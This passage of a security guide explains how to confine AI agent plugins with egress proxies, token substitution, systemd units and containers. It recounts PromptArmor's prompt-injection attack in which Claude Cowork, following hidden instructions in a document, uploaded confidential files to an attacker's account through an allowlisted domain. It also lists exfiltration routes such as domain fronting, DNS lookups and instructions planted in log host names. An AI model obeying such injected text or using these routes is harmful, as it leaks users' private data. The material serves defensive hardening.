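UDP usually fails as well. Claude Code's sandbox does not carry UDP, and Docker says its agent sandboxes block UDP and raw TCP connections. Codex's proxy, however, can carry UDP through SOCKS5. HTTP/3 runs over UDP, but most clients fall back to an older version of HTTP. Video calls and some games and monitoring tools have no such fallback.

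Claude Code sends Git's SSH connections through its proxy. This works on Linux once the user allows the host, but fails on macOS because the tunnel can't authenticate to the proxy, so the user has to switch the repository to HTTPS. Plain `ssh`, `scp` and `rsync` over SSH fail on both systems. Anthropic suggests running such commands outside the sandbox, but this is a poor choice for a plugin because it removes the file limits along with the network limits.

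### Checking the host name or the whole request

A proxy that checks only the host name ensures that the connection goes to an address api.tracker.example uses, because the proxy looks up the name itself. But the plugin still chooses which site at that address receives the request. When a program starts a connection with TLS, the encryption used by HTTPS, it normally names the site it wants in readable form. A hijacked Tracker could give a different name there from the one it gave the proxy. A stricter proxy reads this second name and requires the two to match.

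The plugin can still name the permitted site in both places and ask for a different one inside the encrypted request. This is called domain fronting, and it works only if the hosting network accepts the mismatch. Many networks now reject it, but a plugin's user rarely knows which network a service will use in the future. Anthropic warns that code in Claude Code's sandbox may be able to reach forbidden hosts this way.

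To check the request itself, the proxy has to decrypt it, which is called terminating TLS. The proxy poses as api.tracker.example, decrypts what Tracker sends, applies its rules and makes its own encrypted connection to the real service. Decryption lets it see the method (such as GET for reading or DELETE for deleting), the path, the account key and the contents.

| What a hijacked Tracker attempts | Check of the host name | Check of the whole request |
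|---|---|---|
| Connect to another host | Refused | Refused |
| Reach another site at the same address | May succeed | Refused if the proxy checks the site named in the request |
| Upload the project with an attacker's key | Succeeds | Refused if the proxy checks the key |
| Delete every ticket | Succeeds if the token allows it | Refused if the rules exclude deletion |
| Put source code in a permitted comment | Succeeds | Usually succeeds |

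The problem in the last row has no good technical solution. A proxy can recognise a private key by its format, but it can't tell whether the developer wanted source code included in a ticket comment. Restricting a plugin to read requests doesn't solve this either, because the plugin can send data out in a URL path or search term. Codex's proxy has a limited mode that permits only read methods. In that mode, it blocks ordinary HTTPS connections unless it can decrypt them, because encryption hides the request method.

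#### The certificate and its costs

Tracker would normally reject a proxy that impersonated the web service. Programs accept a site's certificate only if an issuer they trust, called a certificate authority, has signed it. The administrator therefore creates a private authority for the proxy and adds its certificate to the list that Tracker trusts. The launcher can mount this list only in Tracker's file tree, so the developer's browser does not trust the proxy.

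This weakens privacy because the proxy now handles every ticket and token in readable form, and its logs or a flaw in its code could leak them. Anyone who obtains the private authority's key can pose as any website to Tracker, so the key must stay outside the sandbox. Zhao proposes a temporary authority for each session, which limits how long a stolen key is useful. The proxy must also check the real service's certificate properly, because Tracker no longer does.

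Some languages and tools keep their own lists of trusted certificate authorities, so the administrator of a decrypting proxy may need to add its authority to several lists. A program that accepts only one particular certificate will reject the proxy's. With a decrypting proxy on macOS, tools written in Go, such as GitHub's command-line program, may need a Claude Code setting that weakens network isolation.

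Claude Code users can substitute their own proxy, but Claude Code's domain lists, approval prompts and local-address check then stop applying to that traffic. Commands normally have two proxy ports available. If the user replaces the proxy on only one of them, a command can use whichever proxy has the looser rules.

Many plugins can work without the certificate. If Tracker lets users set the address of its web service, the launcher can set it to `http://127.0.0.1:3128`. Tracker then sends unencrypted requests to the relay, and the proxy makes the encrypted connection to api.tracker.example. The unencrypted traffic never leaves the machine, and the proxy can inspect every request. Anthropic documents this method for Claude Code's calls to Claude. It is the best option for a plugin that uses one service and lets users configure the address.

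A proxy can inspect a request fully and still miss some of its effects, because the approved server may contact other machines. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports that a flaw in the network filter of Vercel Sandbox, a service for running code in isolation, could let data reach an unapproved server through an approved one.

### How files left Cowork through an approved domain

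By default, Claude Cowork lets outgoing web traffic reach only listed domains. In *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, Willison (2026) describes this limit as protection against prompt injection that steals data. In mid-January 2026, two days after Cowork's release, the security company PromptArmor showed that files could get out despite this limit.

PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrates an attack in which a user gives Cowork a folder of confidential property records, adds a document from the internet that contains hidden instructions, and asks for an analysis. Claude follows the instructions and uploads a loan estimate, which contains financial figures and partial social security numbers, to Anthropic's file service. The service's domain is on Cowork's list of allowed domains, but the request uses the attacker's API key instead of the user's, so the file goes to the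 attacker's account. Cowork never asks the user for approval.

PromptArmor used Claude Haiku, a small model, in this demonstration. In a second test targeting a developer, Claude Opus 4.5 sent out customer records through the same weakness. According to PromptArmor, the researcher Johann Rehberger had reported the weakness in Claude's chat product before Cowork existed, and Anthropic had acknowledged the report but not fixed the problem. Newer models may follow such instructions less often, but the proxy would have allowed the upload regardless of why the model attempted it.

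Anthropic confirmed the incident. Its engineers had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations, and they now suggest treating each entry as a "capability grant", because an entry permits every function the domain offers to anyone, including uploads to other customers' accounts. On this view, adding github.com to an allowlist permits publishing as well as downloading. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) takes a similar position and proposes limits within services, such as restricting which accounts a plugin may contact in a messaging app. It found in May that only some agents had even basic network filtering.

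Anthropic fixed the flaw with another proxy, which decrypts traffic to its API. This proxy passes only requests that carry the token Anthropic issued to that Cowork session, so a request with an attacker's key fails. It also removes the option of having Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere. The proxy runs in Cowork's virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a request by Cowork from one by any other customer's program.

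Tracker has the same weakness if anyone can open an account at tracker.example. A hijacked Tracker could upload the project with the attacker's token, and a host-name check would allow the upload. Tracker's proxy can apply Anthropic's fix because Tracker's requests arrive on their own socket. The proxy should delete any credentials Tracker sends and add the user's token. It also has to refuse requests to functions that need no account, such as a public upload form.

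Anthropic's engineers note that the allowlist proxy they wrote themselves failed, while the virtual machine and kernel features they relied on did not. This is a reason to start from an established proxy such as Envoy or Squid and keep the custom rules short.

### Keeping the real token out of the plugin

If the proxy adds the token, Tracker doesn't need to have it. But many programs won't start without a token, so the launcher gives Tracker a placeholder, a meaningless value that looks like a token. Tracker puts the placeholder in its requests, and the proxy replaces it with the real token if the request is going to api.tracker.example. If the request is going anywhere else, the proxy either leaves the placeholder unchanged or blocks the request.

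Plugins often have much easier access to tokens than this. *Caging the Agents* reports an audit that found 12 API keys in a shell startup file. The fix was to move the keys to a separate container that adds them to outgoing requests. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a gateway on another machine that replaces a placeholder with the real secret only after authorising the particular call. A plugin that bypasses the gateway finds no long-lived secret on its own machine.

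Claude Code offers placeholders for shell commands, and its documentation shows where the method can go wrong:

- **The proxy has to see the request.** If it can't decrypt the connection, the placeholder reaches the service unchanged and the login fails. The real token stays safe.
- **The token needs its own list of hosts.** Without one, Claude Code's proxy inserts the token in requests to every allowed domain.
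- **A file may stay readable.** When a user masks only part of a credential file and the pattern matches nothing, Claude Code by default leaves the whole file visible to commands.
- **Some services sign their requests.** Amazon's cloud expects a signature calculated from the request and the secret key, so the proxy has to calculate a new one. It can't do so for some requests, including streaming uploads.

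Substitution prevents a hijacked Tracker from sending the token to an attacker or leaving it in a log, and the attacker loses access as soon as Tracker stops. It doesn't prevent misuse of the token while Tracker is running, because the proxy adds the token to harmful requests as well as useful ones.

#### Binding a secret to certain requests

Aegis OS narrows this misuse by binding each secret to a domain, a set of HTTP methods and a path prefix. In Zhao's example, a GitHub token works for reading and posting under `/repos/acme/` and for reading the user's profile. The proxy blocks requests that use the token to create a gist (a shared snippet), because a gist could make private code public without leaving the permitted domain. The proxy normalizes each path before checking it, so a path can't start with a permitted prefix and then lead elsewhere. It also searches URLs and the first 64 KiB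 of request bodies for private keys and tokens in known formats.

For Tracker, similar rules could be:

| Method and path at api.tracker.example | Decision |
|---|---|
| GET under /projects/app/ | Add the token |
| POST to /projects/app/comments | Add the token |
| Any DELETE request | Refuse |
| Anything under another project | Refuse |

Zhao ran two groups of ten network attacks on this system. In the first, a sandboxed program tried to send a secret to forbidden domains, both through the proxy and around it. The second consisted of attempts to send the token to permitted domains where it didn't belong, use it for forbidden functions at GitHub, or hide other secrets in permitted requests. None of the 20 attacks succeeded. All ten in the first group worked when the network block was switched off, and all ten in the second worked when the rules on secrets were removed.

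These results show that the two controls do separate jobs. They are weaker evidence about unexpected attacks because, as the paper acknowledges, Zhao wrote each group of attacks to test a particular control. The paper's comparison with existing agent sandboxes is also too harsh. All 20 attacks succeeded against its model of such a sandbox with network access on, but that model, unlike Claude Code's sandbox, evidently had no list of permitted domains. There is little other research to compare these results with. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey published in July, lists only one paper under control of outgoing traffic.

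Zhao acknowledges two remaining gaps in Aegis. First, a plugin with permission to post tickets can put source code in one, or encode a secret so that the search doesn't recognise it. Second, the rules on methods and paths work for programs that open their own HTTPS connections only after someone has set up the proxy's certificate.

### Name lookups can carry data

As with the local name resolver, a lookup can leak data even when no connection follows. In Tracker's setup, only the proxy looks up names, and only after checking the allowlist. If it first looked up every name to see whether the name was local, it would send any secret contained in the name before refusing the request.

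Wildcards reopen part of this channel. If `*.tracker.example` is on the list, the plugin can choose the first part of the name, and the lookup sends it to the name servers of tracker.example. This is harmless if one company runs all of those servers, but riskier for a hosting domain whose customers control their own subdomains.

The Kubernetes design in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* lets an agent contact the cluster's name service directly. A process there could send data out through name lookups unless the name service or the network policy also limits which names it may request.

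### Recording refused requests

The proxy should log each refusal with the time, the plugin, the host and port, and the reason. Tracker has one destination, so any refusal is worth investigating. It may mean that someone has hijacked the plugin, or an update has added usage reporting or a second server for attachments. Whoever maintains the allowlist should decide whether to allow a new server. OpenAI likewise requires approval for unfamiliar domains when its own staff use Codex.

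A URL's path or search terms may contain private data, so a decrypting proxy should leave search terms, request contents and credentials out of its logs. The plugin also chooses the host names that appear in the logs, so a hijacked plugin could put instructions in them for an agent that later reads the logs.

A log of refused requests would not have revealed the Cowork theft, because the proxy allowed the upload. Anthropic notes that, in logs generally, data theft through a permitted function looks like a successful, authorised call. Recording the method, path and amount of data for permitted requests gives an investigator more evidence. If Tracker normally sends short comments, a 40-megabyte upload to api.tracker.example would stand out.

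## Running a plugin as a confined systemd service

Systemd, the service manager on most Linux distributions, starts background programs, restarts them after a crash and collects their logs. An administrator describes each program in a short text file called a unit file, which can also set limits on the program. Systemd applies these limits before the program's code runs, so one unit file can replace the sudo rule and the bubblewrap command from the earlier sections.

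This arrangement suits servers with long-running plugins, because the plugin starts with the same limits every time and the server already has systemd. Lennart Poettering, one of systemd's creators, says in ADMIN Magazine's *The achievements of and plans for systemd* that administrators can now sandbox ordinary services fairly easily while keeping them part of the host system. This integration with the host is the main practical difference from a container, which brings its own file tree. Systemd is less convenient on a laptop where a developer opens a new project every week, because adding a system service requires administrator rights.

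### Formatter's unit files

Formatter uses the stdio transport, but a program that systemd starts isn't connected to the agent program's input and output. Socket activation solves this. Systemd listens on a socket and starts the plugin when the agent program connects. The first file describes the socket:

```
# /etc/systemd/system/formatter-app.socket
[Socket]
ListenStream=/run/formatter-app.sock
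SocketUser=dev
SocketMode=0600
Accept=yes
MaxConnections=4

[Install]
WantedBy=sockets.target
```

The second describes the program and its limits:

```
# /etc/systemd/system/formatter-app@.service
[Service]
ExecStart=/opt/formatter/bin/formatter
WorkingDirectory=/srv/work/app
StandardInput=socket
StandardError=journal
RuntimeMaxSec=12h
Slice=plugins.slice

User=formatter
SupplementaryGroups=proj
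UMask=0007
NoNewPrivileges=yes
CapabilityBoundingSet=

ProtectSystem=strict
ProtectHome=yes
TemporaryFileSystem=/srv:ro
BindReadOnlyPaths=/srv/work/app
BindPaths=/srv/work/app/src /srv/work/app/tests
PrivateTmp=yes
PrivateDevices=yes
ProtectProc=invisible
Environment=HOME=/tmp

PrivateNetwork=yes
RestrictAddressFamilies=none
RestrictNamespaces=yes
SystemCallFilter=@system-service
SystemCallFilter=~io_uring_setup io_uring_enter io_uring_register
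SystemCallErrorNumber=EPERM
SystemCallArchitectures=native

MemoryHigh=400M
MemoryMax=512M
TasksMax=64
```

In the agent program's settings, the plugin's command becomes `socat STDIO UNIX-CONNECT:/run/formatter-app.sock`. A session then goes as follows:

1. The agent program starts socat, which connects to the socket. The socket's mode lets only the developer's account and root connect.
2. Systemd accepts the connection and starts a new copy of the service for it.
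3. Systemd sets up the limits, switches to Formatter's account and runs Formatter with the connection as its standard input and output.
4. When the agent program closes its end, Formatter reads the end of its input and exits. Systemd then kills any processes that Formatter left running.

If Formatter hangs instead of exiting, `RuntimeMaxSec=` stops it after 12 hours. `StandardError=journal` is easy to forget, but without it, error messages normally go to the same place as standard output, where they would corrupt the protocol messages.

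The agent program needs no sudo rule, because any program allowed to connect to the socket can start Formatter. This works even if the agent program runs in a sandbox that sets the no-new-privileges flag, as long as the sandbox lets it reach the socket. However, Formatter receives no arguments, environment variables or working directory from the agent program, so the unit file has to name the project. Each project therefore needs its own pair of files.

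#### Account and privileges

`User=` names the fixed account from the earlier section, and `SupplementaryGroups=` adds the group that can write to the project. The empty `CapabilityBoundingSet=` removes every capability, and `NoNewPrivileges=` sets the no-new-privileges flag.

System services have a umask of 022 by default, so the unit sets 007 for any directories without default ACL entries.

Some plugins come with their own unit file, which an administrator should read before installing. If a command in the file begins with a plus sign, systemd runs it without applying `User=`, `SystemCallFilter=` and several other limits. A malicious package could therefore run a preparatory command as root from a unit that otherwise looks strict. If a file is not malicious but too permissive, an administrator can use `systemctl edit` to add settings that override it. Ctrl.blog's *systemd service sandboxing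 and security hardening 101* does this for a web server with six extra lines.

#### Files

`ProtectSystem=strict` makes the whole file tree read-only except for /dev, /proc and /sys, which have their own settings. `ProtectHome=yes` makes /home, /root and /run/user inaccessible. The /run/user directory contains the sockets of the developer's own service manager and desktop programs.

The next three lines tell systemd to mount an empty, read-only directory over /srv, which hides every other project there, including those that the group proj could write to. Systemd then mounts the current project as read-only and mounts src and tests over it as writable.

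If the project is in the developer's home directory, `ProtectHome=tmpfs` lets systemd mount it at the same path inside the service, but `ProtectHome=yes` doesn't. The `tmpfs` setting covers the home directories with empty ones in which systemd can create mount points, so the project doesn't have to move to /srv. The real home directory can keep mode 700, because systemd makes the mount as root and the path inside the service leads through new directories that anyone may search.

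As with bubblewrap, a writable mount doesn't grant write permission. Systemd's manual says paths in `ReadWritePaths=`, a similar setting, have the same access modes inside the service as outside it, and the same holds for `BindPaths=`. If Formatter can't change src/main.py, a "Read-only file system" error points to a problem in the unit file, while "Permission denied" usually points to a problem with the account or group.

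`PrivateTmp=` gives Formatter its own /tmp and /var/tmp and deletes their contents when Formatter exits. `PrivateDevices=` leaves harmless devices such as /dev/null and removes disks and other hardware. `ProtectProc=invisible` hides other accounts' processes, so Formatter can no longer read their command lines.

The unit still falls short of the policy for Formatter, which made everything else absent, because Formatter can read whatever all accounts can read in /etc, /var and /opt. An administrator can cover more directories with `TemporaryFileSystem=` and mount back what Formatter needs, but each addition takes some testing. Systemd's developers warn that a file system mounted on the host while the service is running, such as a newly attached drive, also appears inside the service and is writable there even below a read-only directory, which leaves only file permissions to protect it.

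#### Network access and system calls

`PrivateNetwork=yes` puts Formatter in an empty network namespace, but Formatter can still reach Unix sockets that appear as files. Formatter doesn't need to open any sockets, so the service also sets `RestrictAddressFamilies=none`, which blocks them all with a seccomp filter. The filter doesn't affect the connection that systemd passes in, so Formatter can still communicate with the agent program.

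The filter doesn't cover socket pairs, which are harmless here, or `io_uring`. Systemd's recommended set of system calls, `@system-service`, includes `io_uring`, so the second filter line removes it by name. The set already leaves out calls for mounting file systems, changing the clock and restarting the machine. Listing permitted calls is safer than listing forbidden ones because new kernel versions add calls.

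`SystemCallErrorNumber=EPERM` makes a refused system call return an error instead of killing the process, which is the default. `SystemCallArchitectures=native` refuses 32-bit calls, which could otherwise get around the socket filter. `RestrictNamespaces=yes` stops Formatter from creating namespaces, but it has to be removed for a plugin that uses bubblewrap or a browser with its own sandbox.

Another common hardening setting, `MemoryDenyWriteExecute=`, is left out on purpose because it prevents a program from generating machine code as it runs, which Node.js and many other language runtimes do for speed.

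#### Memory and processes

A faulty plugin can also exhaust the machine's memory or start processes without end. When Formatter passes the `MemoryHigh=` limit, the kernel slows it down and reclaims memory from it. If it can't stay below `MemoryMax=`, the kernel kills a process in the service. Systemd's developers recommend `MemoryHigh=` as the main control and `MemoryMax=` as a last resort. `TasksMax=` limits the total number of processes and threads, so a very low value can stop an ordinary program from starting.

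These limits apply to each copy of Formatter. A slice, which is a named group of services, can set a limit for all plugins together:

```
# /etc/systemd/system/plugins.slice
[Slice]
IPAddressDeny=any
MemoryMax=2G
TasksMax=256
```

The slice also blocks all internet addresses for every plugin in it, even if a unit file omits the network settings. Individual units can add exceptions.

### Temporary accounts

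With `DynamicUser=yes`, systemd creates an account when the service starts and releases it when the service stops. The administrator doesn't have to create one for each plugin. The setting also switches on other limits:

| Implied setting | Effect |
|---|---|
| `NoNewPrivileges=yes` | The plugin can't gain privileges from the programs it runs |
| `RestrictSUIDSGID=yes` | The plugin can't put set-user-ID or set-group-ID bits on files or directories |
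| `ProtectSystem=strict` | The file tree is read-only apart from listed exceptions |
| `ProtectHome=read-only` | Home directories are read-only |
| `PrivateTmp=disconnected` | Temporary directories are private and exist only in memory |
| `RemoveIPC=yes` | Systemd deletes the plugin's shared memory and message queues when it stops |

A unit can't switch off the first two or the last. `ProtectHome=read-only` still lets the plugin read any home directory whose permissions allow it, so the plugin's unit should also set `ProtectHome=yes`.

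A temporary account is a poor choice for Formatter. Systemd assigns the account a user ID from the range 61184 to 65519 and reuses it later. If Formatter created helper.py in the project, the file would still belong to that user ID after Formatter stopped, and an unrelated service given the same ID would own the file. The manual therefore warns against combining `DynamicUser=` with `BindPaths=`. `RestrictSUIDSGID=` may also cause trouble in the example project, whose directories have the set-group-ID bit. New subdirectories inherit the bit, but a program that explicitly copies a directory's mode gets an error.

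Tracker only reads the project, so it leaves no files there and a temporary account works well. It still needs permission to read. The ACL entry from the earlier section names user 2002, which the temporary account won't have, so the administrator grants the permission to a group instead:

```
groupadd --system projread
setfacl -R -m g:projread:rX,d:g:projread:rX /srv/work/app
```

The unit then lists projread in `SupplementaryGroups=`. No person has to belong to this group.

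A changing user ID causes the same problem for firewall rules. The `NFTSet=` setting makes systemd put the account's current user ID into a set that nftables rules can refer to. It can do the same for the service's control group ID, so the administrator no longer has to reload the rules after systemd recreates the group.

Systemd derives the temporary account's name from the unit's name. If an ordinary account with that name already exists, systemd uses it instead, which can defeat the purpose of the setting. Tracker's unit is called tracker-app to avoid a clash with the existing tracker account.

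### Tracker's unit files

Tracker runs all the time and keeps state, so a separate copy for each connection would be awkward. Its socket file contains only the `ListenStream=`, `SocketUser=` and `SocketMode=` lines, with `ListenStream=` set to `/run/tracker-app.sock`. Without `Accept=yes`, systemd passes the listening socket itself to a single copy of Tracker, which accepts the connections. Tracker's code has to support this.

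```
# /etc/systemd/system/tracker-app.service
[Service]
ExecStart=/opt/tracker/bin/start
WorkingDirectory=/srv/work/app
Restart=on-failure
Slice=plugins.slice

DynamicUser=yes
SupplementaryGroups=projread
UMask=0077
CapabilityBoundingSet=
StateDirectory=tracker
StateDirectoryMode=0700

ProtectHome=yes
TemporaryFileSystem=/srv:ro /run
BindReadOnlyPaths=/srv/work/app
BindReadOnlyPaths=/run/plugin-proxy/tracker:/run/proxy
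PrivateDevices=yes
ProtectProc=invisible

PrivateNetwork=yes
IPAddressAllow=localhost
RestrictAddressFamilies=AF_UNIX AF_INET
Environment=HTTPS_PROXY=http://127.0.0.1:3128

LoadCredential=token:/etc/plugins/tracker-token
Environment=TRACKER_TOKEN_FILE=%d/token
```

The lines from Formatter's unit for namespaces, system calls, memory and tasks belong here too.

`StateDirectory=` creates /var/lib/tracker, makes it writable for Tracker and puts its path in an environment variable. If Tracker runs under a temporary account, systemd stores the files in /var/lib/private, which ordinary accounts can't enter. An unrelated service that later gets the same user ID therefore can't reach them. If Tracker has a fixed account, it needs `StateDirectoryMode=0700` because the default mode, 0755, lets every account look inside the directory.

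Tracker reaches the filtering proxy through the mounted socket and local relay from the previous section, so it needs both Unix and IPv4 sockets. The slice's block also applies inside the network namespace, so Tracker needs the exception `IPAddressAllow=localhost` to reach its own relay.

Because Tracker may open Unix sockets, the unit has to hide the ones Tracker shouldn't use. `TemporaryFileSystem=` covers /run, where most of them are, and `PrivateTmp=` hides the X11 socket in /tmp. The administrator should start a shell under the same settings and check that /run contains only what Tracker needs.

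The same mount protects the proxy's socket from other programs. If only the proxy's account can enter /run/plugin-proxy on the host, no other plugin can reach the sockets inside. Tracker can still reach its socket because systemd mounted its directory at a different path. The socket's permissions can then allow any account to connect.

### Two ways to reach the proxy

A shorter configuration leaves Tracker in the host's network and filters addresses. Ctrl.blog's *systemd application firewalls by example* shows a service that goes online through a proxy on the same machine, with these two lines:

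```
IPAddressDeny=any
IPAddressAllow=localhost
```

Systemd checks the second list first, so the service can reach only local addresses. `localhost` covers 127.0.0.0 to 127.255.255.255 and the IPv6 equivalent, so the service can still connect to every database, debugger, development server and name resolver that listens on the machine.

The article suggests narrowing this by having the proxy listen on its own address, such as 127.100.90.50, and allowing only that address. The plugin then can't reach programs that listen only on 127.0.0.1, but it can still reach programs that listen on all of the machine's addresses, because those accept connections to 127.100.90.50 too.

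| What Tracker can reach on the machine | Address filter, all of localhost | Address filter, one local address | Private network and a mounted socket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs listening on 127.0.0.1 | Yes | No | No |
| Programs listening on all addresses | Yes | Yes | No |
| Abstract Unix sockets | Yes | Yes | No |
| Unix sockets that appear as files | Unless the unit hides them | Unless the unit hides them | Unless the unit hides them |

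The private network is the better choice for Tracker because it leaves the fewest local services reachable. It requires one relay process and a proxy that can listen on a Unix socket. The address filter is useful when the proxy can't do this, or as a second layer.

Address filters suit the web-page fetcher. Its unit can list `localhost`, `link-local` and the private address ranges in `IPAddressDeny=`, which leaves every other address open. The unit shouldn't add `IPAddressAllow=any`, because a match on that list overrides every denial. The fetcher also has to stay out of plugins.slice, which blocks all addresses. If the machine normally uses a local DNS resolver, the fetcher needs a configuration file that names a public one.

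Neither kind of limit covers network sockets that systemd opens and passes to the service. If a plugin receives a TCP socket this way, the `.socket` unit file needs its own address list. The examples here avoid the problem by using Unix sockets, which carry no internet traffic.

### Passing secrets to a plugin

A token shouldn't go into an `Environment=` line, because any local account can read a unit's environment settings from systemd over the message bus.

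With `LoadCredential=`, the token stays in a file that only root can read. When the service starts, systemd copies the token to a read-only location that only the service's account and root can open. If possible, systemd keeps the copy in memory that the kernel never writes to disk. In Tracker's unit, `%d` stands for that location, so Tracker finds the path of its token file in the variable TRACKER_TOKEN_FILE. A service's credentials can total at most 1 MB.

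`LoadCredentialEncrypted=` works the same way with an encrypted file. The key can come from the machine's security chip, from a secret file on disk or from both. If the key depends on the chip, a copy of the disk isn't enough to recover the token. `SetCredential=` puts the value directly in the unit file, which leaves it as exposed as an environment variable, so it is suitable only for data that isn't secret.

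If the proxy adds the real token to Tracker's requests, the `LoadCredential=` line belongs in the proxy's unit. Tracker's unit can then contain a placeholder, which needs no protection.

### Starting a stdio plugin without a socket file

The command `systemd-run` starts a temporary service without a unit file. With the option `--pipe`, the service uses the command's own standard input, output and error, according to systemd's documentation. An agent program can therefore talk to a plugin through it as if the plugin were an ordinary child process:

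```
#!/bin/sh
exec systemd-run --quiet --pipe --wait --collect \
  -p User=formatter -p SupplementaryGroups=proj \
  -p ProtectSystem=strict -p ProtectHome=yes \
  -p PrivateNetwork=yes -p RestrictAddressFamilies=none \
  /opt/formatter/bin/formatter
```

This is a shortened version, and a real script would repeat all of the unit's settings. As with any system service, the plugin doesn't inherit the agent program's environment variables.

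Starting a system service takes administrator rights. As with the bubblewrap script, root should own the script, and a sudo rule should let the developer's account run only that script, without arguments. The account should not have general permission to use `systemd-run`, because any program running as the developer could then start a service as root. For a plugin in daily use, the socket file is simpler and safer because the agent program needs no extra rights. `systemd-run` is most useful for trying out settings before writing them into a unit file.

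### Services under the user's own service manager

Each logged-in user normally has a separate copy of systemd for their own services. A developer can start a plugin there without an administrator, but many limits are weaker or missing:

| Settings | Under the user's service manager |
|---|---|
| `User=`, `DynamicUser=`, `SupplementaryGroups=` | Unavailable |
| `ProtectProc=`, `ProtectControlGroups=` | Unavailable |
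| `ProtectHome=`, `BindPaths=`, `PrivateTmp=`, `PrivateNetwork=` | Work only inside a user namespace |
| `CapabilityBoundingSet=` | Works only inside a user namespace |
| `NoNewPrivileges=`, `SystemCallFilter=`, `RestrictAddressFamilies=` | Work |
| `MemoryMax=`, `TasksMax=` | Usually work |

Current versions of systemd create the user namespace automatically for most of these settings, but some distributions restrict user namespaces for ordinary accounts. Address filters normally need privileges that the user's service manager doesn't have.

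The plugin also runs under the developer's account. If it can write to the developer's unit file directory, it can remove its own limits for the next start. If it can reach the service manager's socket in /run/user, it can get around them immediately. Where user namespaces work, `ProtectHome=yes` blocks both routes. A user service is a reasonable way to limit the damage from bugs in a trusted plugin, but an untrusted plugin should run as a system service under another account.

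### Settings that fail silently

A unit file can enforce less than it specifies, because systemd skips many limits that the machine doesn't support and runs the service anyway. For example, `ProtectSystem=` has no effect without mount namespaces, and `IPAddressDeny=` has no effect without the kernel feature it depends on. This often happens when systemd runs inside a container. The manual warns against relying on `PrivateNetwork=` alone for the same reason.

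Formatter's unit therefore blocks the network with three separate kernel features: a network namespace, a seccomp filter on sockets and the slice's address filter. If the machine lacks one, the others still work. The file settings have only the separate account as a backup, so an administrator should test them on each machine.

Systemd also ignores any setting it doesn't recognise and starts the service anyway. The setting may be misspelled, or the unit file may have been copied to a machine with an older version of systemd that doesn't support it. The command `systemd-analyze verify` reports unknown settings and missing programs, so it's worth running on every machine that receives the file.

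Limits that do work can cause errors that are hard to recognise. These are the usual signs:

| What the plugin reports | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Read-only file system | `ProtectSystem=` or a read-only mount |
| Permission denied on a project file | Missing group or ACL entry |
| Permission denied under /home | `ProtectHome=yes` |
| No such file or directory, though the file exists | `TemporaryFileSystem=` or `PrivateTmp=` |
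| Address family not supported | `RestrictAddressFamilies=` |
| Network is unreachable | `PrivateNetwork=` |
| Operation not permitted | `SystemCallFilter=` or a missing capability |

### The exposure score

The command `systemd-analyze security` rates a service's restrictions from 0 to 10, where 10 means almost none. It checks a fixed list of settings, weights each missing one by importance and combines the weights into a score. In an example from systemd's manual, the login service scores 4.1, which the command labels "OK". Access to the host's network adds 0.5 to that score and running as root adds 0.4. A unit with no security settings scored 9.6 as of systemd 253, according to *systemd Unit Security*, a website that calculates the same score.

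The list of missing settings is more useful than the score, because it shows an administrator limits they hadn't considered. The score measures how many general restrictions a service has, not whether they match what the plugin needs. If someone replaced the project mounts in Formatter's unit with a single writable mount of the whole project, Formatter could plant Git hooks, but the score wouldn't change. Tracker would get the same score whether its proxy allowed one host or the entire internet.

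Some necessary access makes the score worse. The command counts `SupplementaryGroups=` against a service, though Formatter needs the project's group to edit the project. An administrator could improve the score by adding the account to that group in the system's user database instead, but Formatter would have the same access.

The score also leaves out limits that systemd doesn't apply itself, so a service whose start script runs bubblewrap may score badly and still be well confined. A service with a good score may still be able to use the message bus to get a more privileged program to act for it. Systemd's developers say any such analysis is incomplete without a check of which other services the program can contact.

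SUSE's *Securing systemd* recommends running the command after each change to a unit file. This is sensible, since a rise in the score after an update probably means that the new file has lost a restriction.

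## Running a plugin in a container or virtual machine

A container is a group of processes that the kernel confines with the namespaces, control groups, capabilities and system-call filters described above. It starts from an image, a packaged file tree containing the plugin, its language runtime and its libraries. A container engine such as Docker or Podman unpacks the image, sets up the limits and starts the plugin. None of the host's files appear in the container unless someone mounts them, so the "everything else absent" part of Formatter's policy doesn't need the extra settings that a systemd unit uses to hide files.

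The image also runs with the same library versions on a colleague's laptop or a build server. But updating the host doesn't update the libraries inside the image, so someone has to rebuild the image when a library has a security flaw.

A container shares the host's kernel. If Formatter can exploit a kernel bug, it may escape the container, whatever its image contains. Many images run as root by default, and without user mapping, the kernel treats root in a container as root on the host. An attacker who escapes from such a container therefore controls the machine.

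### A container for Formatter

This command starts Formatter with the same access as before:

```
docker run -i --rm --init --pull=never \
  --user 2001:2001 --group-add 3000 \
  --read-only --tmpfs /tmp \
  --cap-drop ALL --security-opt no-new-privileges \
  --network none \
  --memory 512m --pids-limit 64 \
  --mount type=bind,src=/srv/work/app,dst=/srv/work/app,readonly \
  --mount type=bind,src=/srv/work/app/src,dst=/srv/work/app/src \
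  --mount type=bind,src=/srv/work/app/tests,dst=/srv/work/app/tests \
  --mount type=volume,src=formatter-cache,dst=/cache \
  --env HOME=/cache --workdir /srv/work/app \
  registry.example/formatter@sha256:DIGEST
```

| Option | Effect |
|---|---|
| `-i` | Connects Formatter to the agent program's standard input |
| `--rm` | Deletes the container when Formatter exits, but keeps the named volume |
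| `--init` | Adds a small first process that passes on stop signals |
| `--pull=never` | Uses only an image that is already on the machine |
| `--user`, `--group-add` | Run Formatter under its own account, with the project's group |
| `--read-only`, `--tmpfs` | Make the image's files read-only and add a private /tmp in memory |
| `--cap-drop`, `--security-opt` | Remove every capability and set the no-new-privileges flag |
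| `--network none` | Puts Formatter in an empty network namespace |
| `--memory`, `--pids-limit` | Limit memory and the number of processes and threads |
| `--mount` | Adds the project, its two writable directories and a volume for Formatter's cache |

Docker adds its own system-call filter unless an option turns it off. DIGEST stands for the image's checksum, which always refers to the same image. A name such as `formatter:latest` can refer to a different image after the next download.

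Many examples combine `-i` with `-t`, which adds a terminal. A stdio plugin shouldn't have one, because the terminal mixes error messages into the protocol messages.

`--init` matters because, as Docker notes, the first process in a Linux container ignores a stop signal unless its code handles the signal. Even with `--init`, the container can keep running if the agent program kills the `docker` command outright, so a hung plugin still needs a time limit.

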